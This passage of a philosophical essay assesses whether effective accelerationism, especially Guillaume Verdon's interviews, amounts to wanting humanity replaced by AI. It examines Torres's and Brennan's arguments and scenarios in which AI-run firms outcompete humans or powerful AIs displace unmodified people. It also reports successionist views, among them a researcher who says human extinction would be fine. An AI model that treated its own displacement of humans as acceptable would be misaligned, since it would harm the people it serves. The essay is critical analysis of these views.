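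Successors would give up a larger share of their raw material than of their energy by sparing Earth. Earth holds about half the mass of the four inner planets, and they might want that material to build vast machines around the Sun. But they could use the other three inner planets, the asteroids and the moons of the outer planets first.

The better reply on Torres's behalf is that a successor that cared only about growth wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to save us. It would take the extra hundredth of a second, because it would be weighing a tiny gain against zero. But this reply works only if the successor's concern for us is zero or very close to it. Neutralists, as Torres defines them, think our survival doesn't *much* matter, and when the sacrifice is this small, very little concern is enough to save us.

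Torres compares humans in a posthuman world to the white rhino, whose survival is irrelevant to our economy. By the end of the nineteenth century, hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to fewer than a hundred animals. Conservationists brought it back to many thousands, even though the economy still did not need it. The northern white rhino is nearly extinct. Indifference is dangerous, but the outcome depends on whether anyone cares a little and has the power to act on it.

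Timing is a more serious problem, because no civilization starts out with a whole star's energy. The first powerful AIs would run on Earth and compete with us for land, electricity and water, and here the figures support Torres. Getting from 12 trillion watts to the planet's full capacity takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings. If power use doubled every twenty years, that would take more than 260 years, but if it doubled every year, as a movement devoted to acceleration might hope, it would take less than fourteen. Verdon wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, whose first level is using *all* the energy of the home planet, and sunlight captured by solar panels can't grow crops. A star-scale civilization could easily spare enough energy for humans, but people might starve before it reached that scale.

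The argument gives a decent reason to fear an unmanaged race, but I don't think it makes indifference and pro-extinctionism indistinguishable, even in practice. Suppose someone proposed a treaty that reserved Earth for humans and gave machines the rest of the solar system. A neutralist would not object to humans keeping Earth, but a pro-extinctionist like Shiller would, since other creatures could lead better lives there. E/acc's founders might well refuse the treaty too, but because of their usual distrust of central control.

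### Overt, or hiding in plain sight

Torres admits in *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that many advocates of these ideologies "would vehemently reject the 'pro-extinctionist' label", and writes that the view has been "hiding in plain sight". Three weeks later, Torres called the view overt in another essay, but complained in the next paragraph that its advocates win support by claiming to oppose human extinction, with the help of "linguistic tricks".

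These remarks are consistent if the advocates state their aim publicly but reject Torres's name for it. That is a fair description of Faggella, who openly promotes a successor to humanity in the invitation. It describes e/acc poorly, because e/acc's founding text says openly that it is indifferent to biology but leaves readers to infer the aim of replacing humanity.

Torres replies that e/acc's supporters "might just be marketing" the movement when they deny wanting to get rid of humans. That's possible, but the denial Torres quotes and the "isn't human-centric" line come from different issues of the same e/acc newsletter. Both were written for the same public, so it's hard to see why one should be sincere and the other marketing. If every unsettling remark is taken as sincere and every reassuring one as marketing, nothing e/acc's supporters write could count against the charge.

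### Descendants and massacres

Terminal extinction also covers very different events. It would happen if parents made small changes to their children's genes, generation after generation, until in ten thousand years nobody alive belonged to *Homo sapiens*. It would also happen if machines killed everyone next Tuesday. In the gradual case, though, nobody would have to die early or lose anything they wanted to keep.

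Torres applies the label to people whose hopes are much closer to the gradual case. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He wants to keep his body, transformed and immortal, rather than become a computer program. Torres counts this as pro-extinctionism because the transformed beings would be a new species.

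Torres can reply that speed matters, and that Verdon wants superintelligent machines as soon as possible. Torres accepts that our species will disappear in the very long run, and in the April 2024 Truthdig essay they define humanists as people who oppose our replacement "within the next few centuries or millennia". Torres also stresses consent. Most pessimists and environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas the accelerationist view is compatible with a violent takeover. These are good points about speed and force, but the word "pro-extinctionism" doesn't refer to either.

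Uploading is a harder case. Torres argues that a digital copy of your mind wouldn't be you. If there could be two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense, so a self can't be copied. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. If this is right, and everybody in a society uploaded, they would all die. But they would believe that they were going to live forever. That would be a terrible mistake about personal identity, and it seems odd to describe it as a preference for extinction.

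### Does the acronym help?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that Torres has found a real similarity. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they share assumptions most outsiders would find strange, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant, and says "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what the two parties share. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes shared assumptions for shared beliefs, as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies must accept the rest.

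Brennan also thinks Torres gives too much weight to thought experiments, which ethicists use to find where their principles break down. One example is Torres's inclusion of Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists. Yudkowsky said on a podcast that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would ultimately make that trade. He added that this isn't the trade we face, a qualification Torres reports in one essay but omits from the other. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban the technology, and Verdon, who wants it sooner, so it doesn't distinguish between them by who is making our replacement more likely.

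Torres would answer that the two camps disagree about risk but share a goal. This may be true, and it would matter if both got what they wanted. But it doesn't show that e/acc is pro-extinctionist, because the shared goal is a large posthuman civilization, and the dispute is about whether that civilization would still include humans. Whether Brennan or Torres is right about the acronym, we would still have to read e/acc's own texts to find out what it holds.

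Brennan also says that Torres's criticism comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", and quotes an article in which Torres wanted to slow or completely halt innovation. This has no bearing on whether Verdon would mind if humans died out, though it may be a good reason to reject Torres's politics.

### Torres's own view of extinction

Torres mostly doesn't think the end of our species would be a tragedy in itself. In the bioethics article, Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Longtermists think Being Extinct would be terrible because of all the happy lives that would never happen. Pro-extinctionists, as the article defines them, think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Torres calls themself "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist", someone who thinks extinction is bad only to the extent that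 Going Extinct is bad. On this view, extinction would be horrendous if it involved mass suffering and early death, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, "there would be nothing bad about our extinction".

Yet in *A Tale of Two Extinctions* Torres says that our species "should survive and flourish", and asks readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms". One form is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members propose only that people stop having babies. The equivalence theory implies that nothing is bad about the outcome they want, provided everyone agrees to it.

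Torres softens the conflict in a note to the article. They write that they are not a pro-extinctionist, though they have some sympathy with the arguments for pro-extinctionism, and that they are also drawn to a view they call "humanism", on which our disappearance would be a further loss. The "should" may come from this view. Or Torres may just think that nobody will ask eight billion people for their consent, so any replacement in the near future would in fact be a catastrophe.

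The second explanation makes a stronger case against e/acc, but it moves the argument away from extinction. Shiller, the most explicit pro-extinctionist among them, proposes that we choose artificial children, and Torres's theory would give little reason to object if everyone freely did so. On that theory, the main objection to e/acc should be that it invites a competition in which people are unprotected and might lose.

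## What e/acc supporters say about human survival

Verdon has answered that worry in public more than once. In December 2023, soon after Forbes named him, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. He replied that "the most likely future is one where humans augment themselves with AI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He thought this had already begun with the phones we carry everywhere, and expected wearable devices that share what we see. He also expected AI with no tie to biology, and said "both will coexist". Humanity might "dilute" itself, he said, in the sense that many workers would be AIs, but this would make people more prosperous.

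He said several other things in that interview that are hard to reconcile with wanting humans to go extinct. He spoke of a "responsibility to the future humans we could carry" if civilization grew. He wanted people to become "formidable as humans", so that neither an AI nor an alien civilization could catch them unprepared. He also said that e/acc and effective altruism were both trying to "ensure humanity flourishes", but disagreed about how to measure progress.

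The call for "pro-population growth policies" that Torres quoted comes from a list of four goals, which Fridman read aloud to him. The others are to harness more energy "as a species", create artificial general intelligence (AGI), and develop the transport that would let humanity spread beyond the Earth. The meaning of "humanity" can be unclear in this literature, but a policy of population growth normally means more babies, which would be hard to reconcile with a plan to do without people.

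But Verdon only predicted that humans and machines would coexist; he didn't promise to defend that coexistence. In the same answer he said that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If that configuration turned out to be machines alone, the principle of maximal growth would give no reason to preserve humans.

### Supporters who argue from human benefit

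In his manifesto of October 2023, Marc Andreessen judges technology by what it does for people. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land but reverses Land's judgement, writing that the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He thinks the Earth is badly underpopulated and could hold 50 billion people or more, with further growth on other planets. He plainly wants those people to exist, though he may be wrong about what AI will do to them.

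Lonsdale interviewed Verdon for his own podcast, and they discussed how e/acc fits with religion. Lonsdale presents e/acc as a way to inspire a cultural and then a technological renaissance in the West, which is very different from a plan for human extinction.

Giulio Prisco, the Extropian who endorsed the "will of the universe", is closer to Verdon. In his Turing Church newsletter, his unusual reason for sending humans into the solar system before we move to new substrates is "to keep the spirit alive and strong". Human settlers would keep up enthusiasm for a project whose later stages need a different kind of body. But Prisco is describing what he hopes we will become, and he doesn't suggest that anything should displace us.

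Prisco also liked Verdon's idea that people can "fork" e/acc, as programmers copy software and change it. Verdon told Fridman that the movement is a very thin framework whose one core thesis is that the process of adaptation that produced us is good and should continue. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already made a fork called d/acc, which Verdon described as a middle ground between e/acc and the AI safety camp. Someone can accept the core thesis and think human survival matters more than anything, or hardly at all, so one supporter's statement is weak evidence of what another believes.

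### Wolves, dogs and markets

Fridman then put to Verdon an argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks that natural selection favours AIs over humans and that this could drive us extinct. Neither Fridman nor Verdon mentioned Torres, but the argument is close to the strongest part of Torres's case.

Verdon agreed that AIs are evolving, and said the market selects among them. Companies run the AI systems that customers find useful and drop the others, so the systems that multiply are the ones that serve us. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI alone would outcompete humans and AI working together.

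The comparison with dogs depends on who controls the breeding. Dogs suit us because for thousands of years people chose which ones bred. Customers have the same power over AI only while they do most of the spending. Suppose people spend 100 units a year on AI services, and firms run by AIs spend 1 unit on purposes of their own. If the firms' spending doubles every year while ours stays the same, it overtakes ours within seven years. From then on, most of the selection favours AIs that are useful to other AIs. Verdon's argument works well for a chatbot in 2023, but Hendrycks was asking about a later stage of AI development.

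Verdon's other safeguard is to hold whoever deploys an AI liable for the harm it does. He said this will lead customers to avoid unreliable systems and independent auditors to appear without any law requiring them. Liability could deal with many ordinary accidents, but it can't do much about the catastrophe Fridman had in mind, because the threat of a lawsuit only deters a company if it expects someone to survive to sue.

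Fridman also asked Verdon to estimate the chance that AI kills all or most humans, but Verdon refused. He said that society is chaotic, so a small uncertainty now becomes an enormous one later, and that evolution has made us dwell on frightening futures more than on pleasant ones. He challenged pessimists to set out the chain of events that leads to disaster and put a probability on each step. At least one step, he said, is usually physically impossible or very unlikely.

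Those are reasonable grounds for distrusting a precise number. But earlier in the interview he had said that, according to the laws of physics, the future will statistically be "better and grander". If the future is too chaotic to estimate the risk of catastrophe, it should also be too chaotic to support that forecast. Even if he is right about growth, humans might not share in it.

### Many AIs instead of one

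Verdon most fears that a few companies and a government will control all the powerful AI. He told Fridman that this was one of the biggest existential risks and far more probable than a scenario like *The Terminator*. To prevent it, he wants many competing AIs, with openly available models never far behind the best private ones.

Verdon borrows part of the argument from quantum computing. Engineers spread each piece of information over many quantum bits, so that a stray particle that corrupts one bit doesn't destroy the information. He wants to spread power in the same way, because if one person or one AI controls everything, an enemy has to corrupt only that one. He added that no central intelligence could run the world well, just as a chief executive couldn't keep up with 10,000 direct reports. He also doesn't expect one AI to leap ahead overnight, because learning to control matter takes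 a huge number of slow and costly experiments.

This is a good argument against tyranny, and AI safety researchers worry about concentrated power too. It is weaker as a defence of humanity, because a balance of power protects the competitors from one another but doesn't protect people too weak to compete. In the late nineteenth century the great powers of Europe kept each other in check, but the same rivalry helped drive them to divide up almost all of Africa in about thirty years.

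Verdon himself supplied the premise for this objection. In 2026 he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because whoever is far ahead can model the others well enough to dominate them. If so, a gap between AIs and ordinary humans should be just as dangerous, however many AIs there are. His answer has to be that we'll keep up by augmenting ourselves, so his whole case for human safety depends on augmentation working fast enough and reaching nearly everyone.

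### "At peace with all these paths"

Hsu recorded the interview in Berkeley during Manifest, a forecasting conference full of people who worry about AI. He put Torres's question about terminal extinction directly, asking Verdon how he would answer someone who doesn't care how marvellous our successors are and says, "If humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that."

Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution selects for creatures that want their own genes to continue. But he thought we should look at the matter impartially. He called for a "substrate-agnostic" morality, and said he was interested in aligning human culture with the continued existence of machines, as well as aligning machines with human wishes. He gives human survival no automatic priority here.

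He went on to describe several possible futures. Humans who stay biological and "static" will, he said, "progressively become low fitness and die out". Others may change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines. There will also be machines with no human component. He expects all of this to happen and said he was "at peace with all these paths happening". He thinks nobody can stop it, so the most people can do is avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there".

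This goes further than what he told Fridman in 2023, when he said that people who rejected the technology would "get left behind" and go back to the forest, where they would at least be alive. Now he was calmly predicting that humans who did not change would disappear, and so accepting that at least part of humanity would be replaced.

He didn't say he wanted this, though, and "die out" may be less violent than it sounds. When Hsu suggested that the slow would lose to the fast, Verdon agreed that "you just get faded out". His example was a pessimist who rents a shed in the middle of nowhere and passes on neither genes nor ideas, which involves no killing. Strictly speaking, no population is static, since, as Verdon pointed out, our genes would keep drifting even if we shut down every machine.

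His claim that nobody can stop progress is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. He warned Hsu about a world government that bans private AI and controls its citizens completely, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." If a government could do that, progress isn't inevitable, and he is choosing to be at peace with the disappearance of unmodified humans even though he would fight tyranny to the death.

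Hsu also suggested a compromise that pessimists might accept: as much experiment and variety as possible, provided that the risk of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon said "you can't make that trade", because the rare extreme events that might destroy us come from the same source as the great breakthroughs. Torres could build a stronger case on this reply than on the line about substrates, since it concerns a decision that people really face. But Verdon also thinks that caution would kill us in the end. In his example, a civilization that has suppressed its technology convinces itself that it needn't think about asteroids, and then one wipes it out. So the two sides disagree partly about which policy is more dangerous for humans, and both can care about the answer.

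Elsewhere in the conversation he seemed to expect people to be around for a long time. He wants AI to lengthen our lives and improve our health, and hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither side is a parasite on the other. He called the biological substrate "totally underexplored". A brilliant human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he guessed that a leading AI model needs something like a megawatt, enough to power 50,000 brains. He would also rather redesign the genes of future Martians than rely on natural selection, which would mean millions of births and many miserable deaths.

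However, he expects AI to close much of that efficiency gap within a decade, and he founded Extropic to help it do so. Closing the gap would remove one of the better reasons for thinking that humans could compete with AI.

He hopes that much of our computing will move to a swarm of satellites around the Sun, putting less strain on the Earth. That would ease the competition for land and electricity that makes the early years of powerful AI so risky. But he described this move as a benefit of acceleration, and proposed no rule to protect people until the satellites are in place.

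### How others read the movement

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, published in November 2023, makes an early version of the charge. It argues that if we take AGI seriously, e/acc's aim is to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". It then softens the claim, saying that the movement as a whole "isn't this explicit or even clear-minded" and that many supporters use AGI as a kind of political totem.

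The author questioned accelerationists and found two camps. Naive optimists said that technology had always been good and AI would be the best technology yet, but showed little interest in how anyone would control it. "Honest extinctionists" said that technology had been good for us because we were the most intelligent beings on Earth, that AGI would end this advantage, and that we might as well accept it. These conversations are evidence that some accelerationists welcomed or accepted extinction, though the author doesn't say how many, or whether they used the e/acc label.

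Verdon doesn't belong in either camp. He has a theory of why AI will stay useful to us, though it has gaps, and he denies that AGI must displace humans. This bears on whether he aims at extinction. Someone who campaigns for higher speed limits may cause more road deaths without aiming at them, and may sincerely believe that modern cars are safe enough. Palladium's inference needs the premise that AGI would be deadly, which the author accepts and Verdon rejects. Likewise, a person who trusts markets to make AI safe can have no preference for biological life and still expect nobody to die.

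Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) places e/acc within "AI successionism", the belief that AI is our rightful heir. The article describes Verdon's view as a duty to build advanced AI as fast as possible, "even at the expense of humanity", though that phrase is the reporter's. In the quotations around it, Verdon speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence and no allegiance to the biological substrate, which is the same evidence of indifference that Torres uses.

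Other people in the article are far more explicit. In September 2025 the reporter attended one of Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" gatherings, in New York, and sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who said it would be fine if no humans survived, since the AIs had learned from human writing and our spirit would live on in them. The guests knew how this would sound, and the organizers admitted the reporter on condition that only the keynote speakers were named. This lends some support to Torres's suspicion that people in the industry hide such opinions. It doesn't show that Verdon hides them, and someone hiding them would not have given Hsu the answers Verdon gave.

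Some of the confusion comes from Land, who wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". In *The No-Human Future*, the philosopher Vincent Lê separates far-right accelerationists from those who dream of technology "lifting humanity towards something close to paradise". He thinks both groups are wrong, but he doesn't accuse the second of wanting humans to die out. Mind Matters' *There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That's Good!* (2026), a commentary on his essay, also distinguishes two accelerationisms, but describes the non-racist one as an AI apocalypse that wipes out all of us "insignificant humans". That description fits Land but not Andreessen's vision of 50 billion people, which the commentary doesn't mention.

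### Allies and irony

As e/acc gained powerful allies, its supporters had more reason to sound respectable. Verdon told Hsu that he was aligned with the Trump administration and approved of its AI policy so far. He also sounded more conciliatory towards his opponents, saying that e/acc had begun as a counterweight to the pessimists and that it was now time for a synthesis, which was why he had come to Berkeley to argue with them.

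He didn't soften the philosophy for a documentary that Hsu described as aimed at a non-specialist audience. In it, he compared the complaint that e/acc isn't centred enough on humans to "yelling at Galileo" for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. If the reassuring statements were only marketing, as Torres suspects, the documentary would have been a good place for more of them.

The jokes are a bigger obstacle to establishing what the movement believes. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc uses "meta-irony" so that outsiders can't tell whether its members are serious, for example when they call thermodynamics their god. Jezos began as a character who made Verdon's thoughts "a bit more extreme", though Verdon felt that the two had since merged. He also said that he had used the humour as camouflage for "deep truths". It would therefore be a mistake for his critics to take every post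 literally or for his defenders to dismiss every alarming one as a joke. Baker-White reported that Elon Musk praised the memes with three fire emojis, but that praise didn't commit him to a theory of cosmic evolution.

Verdon clearly differed from his online persona when he debated the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy in early 2024. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a severe critic of e/acc, distinguished a reasonable Jezos, a bolder one who kept sliding from modest claims to sweeping ones, and a combative one who appeared only on Twitter. The reasonable Jezos briefly admitted that energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This leaves room for valuing people, which a pure energy maximizer couldn't do. After the debate, the combative Jezos accused Leahy online of calling for violence, citing a remark about how states enforce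 the law.

If the Jezos account posted a meme celebrating humanity's replacement, it would therefore be weak evidence of what Verdon believes. His remark about static humans dying out is harder to dismiss, because he spoke seriously and at length to a sympathetic host who had asked him what happens to humans.
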